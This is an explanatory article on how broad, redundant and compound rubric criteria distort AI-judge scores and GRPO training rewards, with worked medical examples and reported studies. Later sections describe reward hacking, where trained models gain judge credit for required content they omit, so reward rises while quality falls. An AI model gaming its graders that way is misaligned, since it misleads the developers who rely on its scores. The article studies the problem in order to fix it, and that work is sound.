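# Rubrics at the wrong level of detail: how broad and redundant criteria distort AI grading and training rewards

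## How an AI judge turns a rubric into a score

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking a piece of work. Schoolteachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and AI researchers now use them to grade text written by large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The grader is usually another language model, known as an AI judge, which marks each criterion as met or not met. The response's score is a weighted sum of these marks. Developers use the scores to compare models, and since 2025 many have also trained models to raise them. A badly written rubric distorts both the comparisons and the training. A criterion can be so broad that good and bad responses both meet it, or several criteria can reward the same quality, which then counts more than once.

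### Why a language model does the grading

Some answers can be graded without a judge, because a program can compare a maths answer with the known result or run code against tests. Medical advice and scientific explanations can't be checked this way because their quality depends on several things, including correctness, completeness, relevance and safety, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Human experts can grade these open-ended answers, but they are slow and expensive, and training needs many grades. Each training run that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues describe in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) took 300 steps with a batch size of 96, so it required grading at least 28,800 responses.

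The simplest way to use an AI judge is to ask for one overall verdict, such as a rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues used such a judge as a baseline, with instructions that explained little beyond 1 being very poor and 10 excellent. The judge then has to decide what counts as quality, how much each aspect matters and how to combine them into one number. *Prosa* (2026), a study of chatbot answers in Brazilian Portuguese, lists the drawbacks: the verdict is harder to reproduce, the reasons behind it stay hidden, and only a strong judge can combine the aspects reliably.

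When an AI judge marks criterion by criterion, it answers a series of narrower questions, and a formula combines the answers into a score. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow three terms from educational assessment to describe how detailed a rubric is. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric gives a separate score for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes/no question. Most rubrics used as training rewards are atomic.

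*CoCA* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, reproduces the instructions for such a judge. The judge receives the user's prompt, the response and the list of criteria, and returns "PRESENT" or "NOT_PRESENT" for each criterion. For the response "Apples are red", the criterion "Mentions apples" is present and "Mentions oranges" is not. "Avoids mentioning strawberries" is also present, since the response doesn't mention them. When a criterion has several requirements, the judge may mark it present only if the response meets all of them.

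### From marks to a score

One of the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate, which neutralizes acid, to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a standard formula multiplies the base deficit (a measure of excess acid) by body weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). But the doctor should start with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is harmful.

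The table below applies five of this rubric's seven criteria, with their original weights and simplified wording, to four invented responses. Response A gives the right dose and the reason for it, and states the formula and its result without showing the arithmetic. Response B shows all the arithmetic, then recommends giving the whole 780 mEq at once. Response C gives the right dose and the reason but no calculation. Response D repeats the patient's figures and suggests calling a specialist.

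| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Shows the steps of the calculation (40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Includes the patient's weight and blood values in the explanation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
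| Points earned, out of 20 | | 17 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Score | | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The formula behind the last row is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $R$ is the score, $k$ runs over the criteria, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is the judge's mark, 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The score is thus the weighted share of criteria met, and it lies between 0 and 1. For response A it is (5 + 5 + 4 + 3) / 20 = 0.85. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. Some researchers skip the division, which changes nothing about the order of responses to a single prompt, since the total weight is the same for all of them.

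Scoring needs a small adjustment for criteria that describe faults. Mahmoud and colleagues give such a criterion a negative weight, award its points when the fault is absent, and divide the total by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Gunjal and colleagues phrase the criterion positively ("avoids misinformation") and give it a positive weight.

They also tried having the judge combine the criteria itself, by reading the whole weighted rubric and returning one rating from 1 to 10. This method, which they call implicit aggregation, did better overall in their experiments than the explicit sum. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubric research, notes that it hides how much each criterion contributed. Most of what researchers know about overlapping criteria therefore concerns the explicit sum, where those contributions are visible.

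### Choosing the better of two responses

The score's first use is to compare two responses to the same prompt. The judge prefers the one with the higher weighted sum, a rule that Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. In the table, A beats C by 0.85 to 0.45, and B beats C by 0.55 to 0.45 even though B recommends the unsafe dose.

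Researchers test a judge on pairs of responses where the better one is already known, and count how often the judge picks it. A judge without a rubric usually sees both responses together and names a winner, and their order can sway its choice. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore ran each pair in *JudgeBench* twice, swapping the order, and counted contradictory verdicts as errors. Under that rule, an inconsistent judge can score below the 50% expected from guessing once per pair. Single-response grading avoids order effects because the judge sees each response alone.

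### Rewarding a model in training

The second use is reinforcement learning. A model produces responses, each response receives a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. A reward that comes from a rubric is called a rubric reward. The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. GRPO works as follows when applied to rubrics.

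1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16, and the DeepSeekMath team 64.
2. The judge scores every response in this group.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. In the standard version, it divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.
5. The result is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect.

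In symbols, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The four responses in the table have a mean score of 0.50. Subtracting the mean from each score leaves +0.35 for A, +0.05 for B, −0.05 for C and −0.35 for D. Dividing these by their standard deviation, 0.25, gives final advantages of +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Training on this group would make B's unsafe recommendation slightly more likely and C's safe one slightly less likely.

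The group mean estimates how well the model ordinarily does on the prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO modifies, needs a second model of comparable size to make that estimate, which takes considerable memory and computation. Because GRPO uses the group mean instead, only differences in rubric scores within the group count. A score of 0.55 counts in B's favor because the mean is 0.50, but the same score would count against it in a group with a mean above 0.55.

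Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the division in step 4 gives too much weight to prompts on which the scores hardly differ. Suppose the four responses had scored 0.535, 0.505, 0.495 and 0.465, ten times closer together than before. The standard deviation would also be ten times smaller, so the advantages would still be +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4, and trivial differences in score would affect training as much as large ones. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), stops at step 3, before the division. It also drops a separate adjustment for response length, which had softened the penalty on long wrong answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without the division, a prompt that the model nearly always gets wrong counts for less, even though its few correct answers may be worth learning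 from.

### Where rubrics come from

The most expensive rubrics come from experts. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Language models can write rubrics much faster. Gunjal and colleagues had models use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. A third source is preference data, which consists of pairs of responses in which people or models preferred one response to the other. A language model reads each pair and writes criteria that distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one.

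Having experts write the rubric may matter less than having a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 34.8% when trained with physician-written rubrics, 35.9% with model-written rubrics that used reference answers, and 32.0% with model-written rubrics that did not. All three results come from one small model, so the gap of about one point between the first two is little evidence of a real difference.

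Rubrics moved gradually from evaluation into training. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) trace this shift back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a fixed set of written principles guided an AI's feedback on every prompt. In 2024, Rule Based Rewards turned natural-language rules directly into rewards, mainly for safety. Rubrics written for a single prompt were still used mainly for evaluation. In July 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* used them as the reward for GRPO training in medicine and science, and later work treats it as the reference point. On HealthBench, its best variant beat training on plain 1-to-10 ratings by up to 31% in relative terms. That variant used implicit aggregation, so the result is stronger evidence for rubrics in general than for the weighted sum.

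The weighted sum is still the norm. *ExecRubrics* (2026), which proposes replacing written criteria with executable checks, describes most existing rubric systems as weighted sums of checklist items. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, October 2026) takes a normalized sum with GRPO as the standard method to improve on.

### Four benchmarks

Much of the evidence on rubric quality comes from four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items.

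- JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues, contains 350 pairs of responses to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and in each pair one response is objectively correct and the other subtly wrong.
- Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) present in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, combines 16,038 pairs on which users of the website Chatbot Arena voted with a further set of responses whose correctness a program can check.
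- HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations with weighted criteria by physicians, on average 11.4 per conversation according to *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026).
- BiGGen Bench covers a wide range of tasks and, as *SPRI* (2025) describes it, supplies each with its own hand-written description of what earns a score from 1 to 5.

JudgeBench and PPE measure whether a judge picks the right response. HealthBench and BiGGen Bench mostly measure how good a model's own responses are, for instance after training on a rubric reward.

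### Two faults in the example

The adapted bicarbonate rubric has one example of each fault. Criterion 5 is so broad that responses A, B and D all earn its 3 points by repeating figures from the question, even though B gives an unsafe dose and D gives none. Criteria 1 and 4 are redundant because a response that shows the steps of the calculation has also applied the formula. Correct arithmetic therefore earns 8 of the 20 points, while the correct dose earns 5.

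## Broad criteria that almost every response meets

In the bicarbonate example, only response C misses the 3 points that criterion 5 gives for repeating the patient's figures, and it loses second place as a result. Without criterion 5, C would lead B, which gives an unsafe dose, by 9 points to 8 out of 17. If C had also copied the figures, it would have led B by 12 points to 11. A criterion that almost every response meets can therefore do more harm than one that all of them meet, because it penalizes whichever response leaves out something trivial.

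A criterion is saturated when every response in the group meets it. It cannot be used to rank them, no matter how important the quality it describes is. The judge has made no mistake here, unlike in the cases Fan and Yoon describe, where a judge gives credit for content that is absent.

Vague wording is an obvious cause. The first two rows of the table below are invented, and the third adapts an example from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with machine-written rubrics.

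| Task | Broad criterion | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Explain whether a tenant can end a lease early | Is relevant to the question | States how much notice the tenant must give |
| Write an advertisement for a bicycle repair shop | Mentions the service offered | States that the shop collects the bicycle and returns it within two days |
| Write a program | Is the code correct? | Handles unusual inputs, in time proportional to the length of the input |

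Any competent model will write about the lease and mention bicycle repair, so the broad versions reward it for having read the prompt. Narrow criteria can be saturated too. "States that Paris is the capital of France" is very specific, but every current model would meet it, because saturation depends on the responses as well as the wording.

### How shared points narrow the gaps

Let $c$ be the share of the rubric's weight that belongs to saturated criteria, and let $Q$ be a response's score on the remaining criteria alone. Every response collects the whole of $c$, so its total score is

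$$R = c + (1-c)\,Q$$

and the gap between two responses is

$$R_1 - R_2 = (1-c)(Q_1 - Q_2)$$

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and every response meets six of them. If one response meets one of the other four and a second meets three, they score 0.7 and 0.9. On those four criteria alone, they would score 0.25 and 0.75. Including the six shared criteria therefore shrinks the gap from 0.5 to 0.2, multiplying it by 0.4, the other four criteria's share of the total weight.

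Criteria that no response meets also shrink the gaps between scores, because they take up weight but add nothing to any score. If their share of the weight is $d$, the score becomes $R = c + (1-c-d)Q$. These criteria lower all scores, whereas saturated criteria raise them.

### Ties and easy passes in evaluation

Saturated criteria add the same points to every score, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so they never make a judge prefer the wrong response of a pair. But they leave fewer criteria that distinguish the responses, which makes ties more common. Ten contested criteria of equal weight allow eleven different scores, while four allow only five. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, counted ties within groups of eight responses to prompts from RubricHub, scored with the ordinary weighted sum. Within a group, 20.6% of the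 pairs of responses had exactly equal scores on the science prompts, and 5.8% did on the medical prompts. Ties can also occur when two responses meet different criteria that add up to the same total.

Broad criteria cause more trouble when responses must reach a fixed pass mark. Li and colleagues used rubric scores to select examples for fine-tuning. They sampled six responses to each prompt and kept the best one if it scored above 0.6. On the ten-criterion rubric above, a response that meets the six broad criteria would exceed 0.6 by meeting just one of the four that separate good answers from bad.

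Saturated criteria also affect averages over many prompts, though less visibly. The difference between two models on each prompt is scaled by that prompt's 1 − c, so if a rubric is 90% saturated, their scores on that prompt can differ by at most 0.1, however much better one answer is. Benchmark designers can remove such criteria before computing scores. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which compares products that write financial research reports, had 3,687 criteria that its judges marked consistently, but only 2,600 of them distinguished between the products. The other 1,087, or 29%, may include criteria that every product failed, so 29% is an upper limit on the saturated share.

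### Weaker updates or magnified errors in training

In training, the effect depends on whether the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group's mean score. The constant $c$ is part of every score and of the mean, so it disappears, but the factor 1 − c stays:

$$A_i = (1-c)\,(Q_i - \text{mean}(Q))$$

The two responses in the example get advantages of −0.1 and +0.1 instead of −0.25 and +0.25, so the prompt has only 40% of the influence on training that its four contested criteria would have had alone. This is a loss if those four criteria are the ones that matter.

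Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which has shrunk by the same factor, so the advantages are −1 and +1 with or without the six saturated criteria. Yazdani and colleagues prove more generally that adding a constant to all the scores in a group, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves standard GRPO's advantages unchanged. Most implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes this result approximate, but the difference matters only when the scores are nearly identical.

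So on paper a saturated criterion does no harm under standard GRPO. But that assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly marks a saturated criterion as unmet for one response, which changes that response's score by an error $e$. Rescaling the scores to undo the compression also rescales the error:

$$\frac{R - c}{1-c} = Q + \frac{e}{1-c}$$

When six of ten criteria are saturated, a wrong mark worth 0.1 changes the score as much as a change of 0.25 in $Q$, the same as failing one of the four contested criteria. When nine are saturated, it changes the score as much as a change of 1 in $Q$, which is the whole range from the worst answer to the best.

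In the extreme case, all eight responses in a group meet all ten criteria, but the judge makes one mistake, so seven score 1.0 and one scores 0.9. Under Dr. GRPO, the misgraded response gets an advantage of −0.09 and the others get +0.01. Under standard GRPO, it gets −2.65, the lowest advantage possible in a group of eight, and the others get +0.38. Standard GRPO therefore strongly penalizes a response that was as good as the rest. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that dividing by a very small standard deviation can also make the updates unstable.

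For a reward that is simply pass or fail, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the size of this effect. If a share $p$ of responses pass, standard GRPO gives a small improvement on the prompt a weight of

$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where Dr. GRPO's weight is always 1. The formula gives 2 when half the responses pass and about 10 when 99% do. Prompts that the model has almost mastered thus count about five times as much as those it gets right half the time.

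Repeated grading gives a rough estimate of how often such mistakes occur. Yazdani and colleagues had their judge, GPT-5.5, grade the same responses on the same criteria three times, and on average 1.27% of verdicts disagreed with the majority. Grading eight responses on six saturated criteria takes 48 verdicts. If errors were spread evenly at that rate, 46% of such groups would contain at least one. The true figure is probably lower for a strong judge, because criteria that almost every response plainly meets should be the easiest to grade. It is probably higher for the small, cheap judges that many training runs use.

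If every response meets every criterion and the judge makes no errors, all the scores are equal. The standard formula for advantages then divides zero by zero, and implementations set the advantages to zero. The model learns nothing from the prompt, although the developer has paid to generate and grade every response.

### How many criteria are saturated

The clearest count comes from Scale AI. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took two models that had not yet had rubric training and sampled groups of responses to 1,300 prompts. The prompts came from HealthBench and the company's own set of questions about images, both with rubrics written by people. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were saturated, depending on the model and the prompts, and no response met another 20% to 33%. Together, these criteria carried 45% to 51% of the reward weight, so about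 half the weight could provide no training signal at that point.

The uninformative criteria included many of the most important ones, which makes the problem worse. Tyagi and colleagues found almost no correlation between a criterion's weight and how much its marks varied within a group, and about half of the highest-weighted criteria had no variation.

Yazdani and colleagues measured a related quantity, the share of criteria on which all the responses in a group get the same mark. It ranged from 52% to 81% across four rubric sets and three models. This figure combines criteria that every response meets with criteria that every response fails, but the saturated share, meaning the criteria that every response meets, can be estimated from the models' scores before training. On RubricHub's science prompts, for example, Qwen3.5-4B met 76.5% of the criteria. Its responses got differing marks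 on 30.7% of all the criteria, so those can account for at most 30.7 of the 76.5 points. At least 45.8 points must therefore come from criteria that every response met. The floors in the table were calculated the same way. For the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the table gives a ceiling instead, because the saturated share can't exceed the share of criteria that the model meets or the share on which all its responses agree.

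| Rubric set | Qwen3.5-4B: same mark for all | Qwen3.5-4B: criteria met | Qwen3.5-4B: saturated, at least | Llama: same mark for all | Llama: criteria met | Llama: saturated, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricHub Medical | 60.5% | 64.1% | 25% | 60.4% | 31.1% | 31% |
| RubricHub Science | 69.3% | 76.5% | 46% | 54.6% | 29.8% | 30% |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* Science | 80.5% | 68.7% | 49% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 47% |
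| RubricBench | 73.4% | 74.7% | 48% | 57.9% | 61.9% | 58% |

The limits are approximate, since the two percentages behind them may average over prompts in slightly different ways. Still, nearly half or more of the criteria were saturated for Qwen3.5-4B on three of the four sets. People wrote the rubrics for one of those three, RubricBench, so machine-written criteria don't fully explain the saturation.

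These figures are also relevant to RubricHub's main claimed advantage, that its criteria separate good responses from better ones. Li and colleagues built the collection because coarse rubrics gave nearly every response a high score. Language models first wrote and merged a set of criteria for each question. Another step then compared two of the best available responses and added criteria for what made them exceptional. In medicine and writing, the finished rubrics average more than 30 criteria per question.

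Li and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that this worked. The first is that scores rise with model size, and even a large model, Qwen3-235B, averages only about 0.6. That leaves room for improvement, but the average doesn't show whether the criteria separate responses from the same model. If every response met the same 60% of the criteria, the average would also be 0.6, and a model could learn nothing from training on that rubric. The table suggests that RubricHub's rubrics are partly like this for small models. They seem to distinguish strong models from weak ones better than they rank eight attempts by the same model, and GRPO depends on that ranking.

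The second kind of evidence comes from training. When Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, replacing the original rubrics with ones from their own method raised its HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. But that replacement changed everything about the rubrics. In a separate test that isolated the step of adding harder criteria, the step raised the HealthBench score from 65.0 to 66.2 and the score on LLMEval-Med, a second medical test, from 75.6 to 79.5. So harder criteria probably help, but most of the gain over the older rubrics came from other changes. The step also keeps all the earlier criteria, so the saturated ones remain but make up a smaller share of the rubric. Adding ten hard criteria to the ten-criterion rubric above would lower that share from 60% to 30%.

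### Saturation as the model improves

In the table, at least 46% of the RubricHub science criteria were saturated for Qwen3.5-4B, while at most 30% of the same criteria were saturated for Llama. Criteria can also become saturated for a single model during training, as all of its responses come to meet criteria that few met at first.

Tyagi and colleagues measure a criterion's usefulness at any moment by the variance of its marks, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of responses that meet it. The variance is 0.09 when one response in ten meets the criterion, peaks at 0.25 when half do, and falls to zero when all do. The criterion's weight stays fixed as the variance changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that each criterion earns the same share of the reward however easy it is, so a model can gain reward by meeting the easy criteria instead of the one that matters. Broad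 criteria are therefore likely to drive much of the early training and then provide little signal once almost every response meets them.

Broad criteria stop providing a training signal in many groups before the model has fully mastered them. If the model meets a criterion 95% of the time, the chance that all eight responses in a group meet it is 0.95⁸, or 66%. In those groups the criterion is saturated, so it can't help correct the model's remaining failures. Larger groups are more likely to include a failure. The chance that every response meets the criterion falls to 44% with 16 responses and 4% with 64.

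*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracks this process in a setup where the rubrics also change. One model, Qwen3-8B, alternates between answering prompts and writing the rubrics for them, and a much smaller model acts as the judge. The researchers first reproduced an existing method that switches between the two tasks on a fixed schedule, and tested it on 100 prompts at five points in training. The share of groups in which all responses scored the same stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then jumped to 44% at step 1,000. Over the second half of training, the model's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. The jump is larger than chance would usually produce with 100 prompts, but it was seen at only one checkpoint.

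Chen and colleagues' method switches to improving the rubrics when too many groups of responses have high and nearly equal scores. In 24.5% of the 32,653 groups they recorded during its training, all the responses scored the same. Every response scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of these tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. They conclude that ties almost always occur because every response already satisfies the rubric, rather than because the rubric rejects them all.

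By comparison, every response scored at least 0.8 in 75.4% of all groups, tied or not, so high scores were normal in this run. About 31% of the high-scoring groups were therefore tied, compared with about 4% of the rest, so ties are strongly associated with high scores. The reason is less certain, because the judge used the rubric to give one overall score without marking each criterion, and there is no record of whether every criterion was met. A small judge may also give the same high score to answers that differ in quality, and some groups may have tied because the model wrote nearly the same answer eight times. Chen and colleagues recognize that last possibility and sort tied groups by how varied the responses are, but the 95.5% figure includes both the groups with similar responses and those with varied ones.

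The share of tied groups did not grow under their method, going from 24.2% around step 50 to 22.4% around step 700. But the average standard deviation of scores within a group fell from 0.073 to 0.064, even though the rubrics were changing.

One of their experiments also supports the argument about magnified errors. The full method excludes groups with tied or nearly tied scores from each update. When the researchers put these groups back, the model's average over eight benchmarks fell from 73.0 to 70.8. The nearly tied groups probably caused the drop, because standard GRPO enlarges their small score differences whether or not those differences reflect quality. Exactly tied groups have zero advantages, so they can't have caused it directly.

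### Why some saturated criteria are worth keeping

Some saturated criteria are worth keeping, rather than deleting or replacing with harder ones, even though they currently provide no training signal. Suppose a medical rubric includes "Does not tell the user to stop a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor", and every response now meets it. Deleting this criterion would change no advantage today, but it would also remove the penalty if the model later began giving such advice. Training might well cause this if, for example, the other criteria reward decisive recommendations.

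If the criterion stays in the rubric, it affects training again as soon as one response breaks it. In a group of eight responses that are otherwise equal, standard GRPO gives that response an advantage of −2.65. The same magnification penalized a good response when the judge made a mistake, so the criterion's value as a safeguard depends on how accurately the judge marks it.

An ordinary criterion is a weak safeguard when a response can make up the lost points on other criteria, as response B's arithmetic made up for its unsafe dose. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) instead puts safeguards in a separate term that subtracts points for a violation and gives none for avoiding one. The safeguard then no longer inflates every score or takes up weight that the other criteria could use. However, the paper's instruction-following experiment set this term to zero,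 so that experiment doesn't test it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria into dimensions and awards a dimension's points only if the response meets all of its criteria, so one violation loses all the points for that dimension.

Tyagi and colleagues take a milder approach. Their method moves weight away from saturated criteria during training but never lets a criterion's weight fall below a minimum, so a criterion still counts if the model starts to fail it.

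The evidence against penalties comes from Li and colleagues, who trained the same model with and without criteria that subtract points for faults. The model scored 63.2 on HealthBench with these criteria and 66.2 without them. They attribute the lower score to the judge, which was less accurate on negative criteria. But HealthBench measures the overall quality of answers, while a safeguard is meant to prevent rare and serious failures. A small loss in average quality could be worth accepting to prevent such failures, and the experiment did not measure how often each model gave dangerous advice.

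Keeping a criterion also costs money, because the judge has to mark it for every response. Grading was the slowest stage of training in every setup that Yazdani and colleagues timed, and having the judge mark only half of the criteria shortened each training step by 24% to 29%. A developer therefore has to choose which criteria to keep, and one reasonable test is whether another criterion would catch the same failure. A response that drifts off the subject would also fail the criteria for specific content, so "Is relevant to the question" adds little protection. But if a response gives all the required medical facts and then tells the user to stop taking a prescribed medicine, only the safeguard against that advice would lower its score.

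## Broad criteria credited without being met

A patient with a new stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, asks a chatbot how often to attend checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the chatbot to ask where the patient lives. The reply only notes that guidelines differ between regions and gives no checkup frequency, yet the judge marks the location criterion as met. Fan and Yoon use this case to introduce "vacuous credit", which is credit given for required content that the response lacks.

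Unlike the marks for a saturated criterion, this mark is wrong, at least by the standard the rubric's writer intended. How wrong it is depends on the wording. Fan and Yoon point out that a remark about regional differences can still earn the mark if the criterion is "considers the patient's location", whereas "asks for the patient's location" specifies what the response must do. A careful human might also give the mark under the first wording, so vacuous credit can come from a vague criterion as well as from a careless judge.

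### Deleting the content that earned the mark

Fan and Yoon tested how much grades depend on the required content. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training, each in two ways. One edit deleted everything needed to meet a particular criterion but kept the generic statements. The other, the control, deleted generic statements and kept the required content. Two judges then graded the original and edited responses with the instructions used in training.

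| Judge | Awards kept after deleting the required content | Awards kept after deleting generic statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% | 11.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% | 25.2 points |

GPT-4o-mini withdrew only 18% of its marks when the required content was removed, compared with 7% when just filler was removed. If the marks had depended on that content, it would have withdrawn nearly all of them, and the first column would be close to zero.

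The test relies on GPT-5.5 having removed all the required content, since a judge would be right to credit anything left. It also doesn't show how often models omit that content on their own, because the researchers had it removed. Their training runs are better evidence of that. When they trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of the two judges, the reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell. A stronger model audited the responses and found vacuous credit throughout training.

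### One false award in a group of four

Suppose a ten-point rubric for the stent question gives 4 points for asking the patient's location, 3 for stating the usual interval between checkups, 2 for listing warning signs and 1 for a reminder to keep taking prescribed medicine. The table shows four invented responses, with advantages calculated by standard GRPO. The judge falsely awards response C the 4 points for asking the patient's location because it remarks that guidelines differ between regions.

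| Response | Criteria it really meets | Correct score | Correct advantage | Score with false award | Advantage with false award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Location, interval | 0.7 | +1.5 | 0.7 | +0.9 |
| B | Location, medicine | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| C | Warning signs, medicine | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.7 | +0.9 |
| D | Interval | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.3 | −1.5 |

One wrong verdict flips two signs, so training now makes C more likely and B less likely, even though B includes a question about where the patient lives and C doesn't.

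In general, a false award worth a share $w$ of the rubric raises one response's score by $w$ and the mean of a group of $G$ responses by $w/G$. Before any division by the standard deviation, the credited response gains

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)$$

relative to the mean, and every other response loses $w/G$. Here those amounts are 0.3 and 0.1. In a group of 16, the others would lose only 0.025 each, but the credited response would gain 0.375, so larger groups protect the bystanders without removing the reward for the omission. Fan and Yoon replayed groups recorded in training and confirmed that removing a false award can reverse the sign of an advantage.

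If the judge credits every response for location, even those that don't ask about it, the criterion behaves like a saturated one, and responses A and B no longer score higher for asking.

### How false credit changes during training

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of what a model learns is false credit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub, in runs that differed only in the training judge. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses as the training judges, using the same rubrics and instructions, but had no influence on training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

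Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria on 300 test prompts, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If a model gains ten credits of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%.

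Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models had the same problem in medicine under the weak judge, where the rate for the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

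The 65% rate covers only new credits, not all marks. Part of the rise may also come from how the rate is defined. A noisy judge will credit some unmet criteria at one checkpoint and not at the one before, and once the model stops making real progress, those random changes make up a larger share of the new credits. But the damage also appeared on a separate test. In medicine, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Each setting had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could account for some of this.

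The low rates under the strong judge are harder to interpret, because some of its "false" credits may be ordinary disagreements. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". On the medical answers, the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, about the same as the panel members checking it, who scored between 79.7 and 80.9. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3.

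### False credits caused by the criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits across the four main runs. GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations for each one, then described in one sentence why the training judge was wrong. A smaller model sorted these descriptions into three families: partly met compound criteria (36.0%), implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%) and imprecise matching (29.4%). The subtypes make it easier to separate faults in the criterion from faults in the judge.

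| Family | What the judge credited | Share | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound | One of several joint requirements | 32.9% | Bundling, plus a judge that skips a part |
| Partly met compound | Fewer items than the criterion asks for | about 3% | Bundling, plus a judge that doesn't count |
| Implicit as explicit | A claim without its required reason, contrast or qualification | 16.6% | Often bundling |
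| Implicit as explicit | A claim the response never states | 17.9% | Judge, with loose wording as an invitation |
| Imprecise matching | Text on the right topic without the precise claim | 21.1% | Judge, with loose wording as an invitation |
| Imprecise matching | A related but different idea | about 8% | Judge |

A compound criterion combines several requirements under one mark. Shen and colleagues give the example of naming George Washington as the first US president and mentioning that he served two terms. If a response does only the first, a strict judge gives no credit and a lenient one gives full credit. When the parts are equally valuable, either mark is wrong by half the criterion's weight. A criterion that requires a recommendation and the reason for it is also compound, although Mahmoud and colleagues put the missing reason in a different family. If those cases are included, up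 to 53% of the false credits involve a criterion with more than one requirement.

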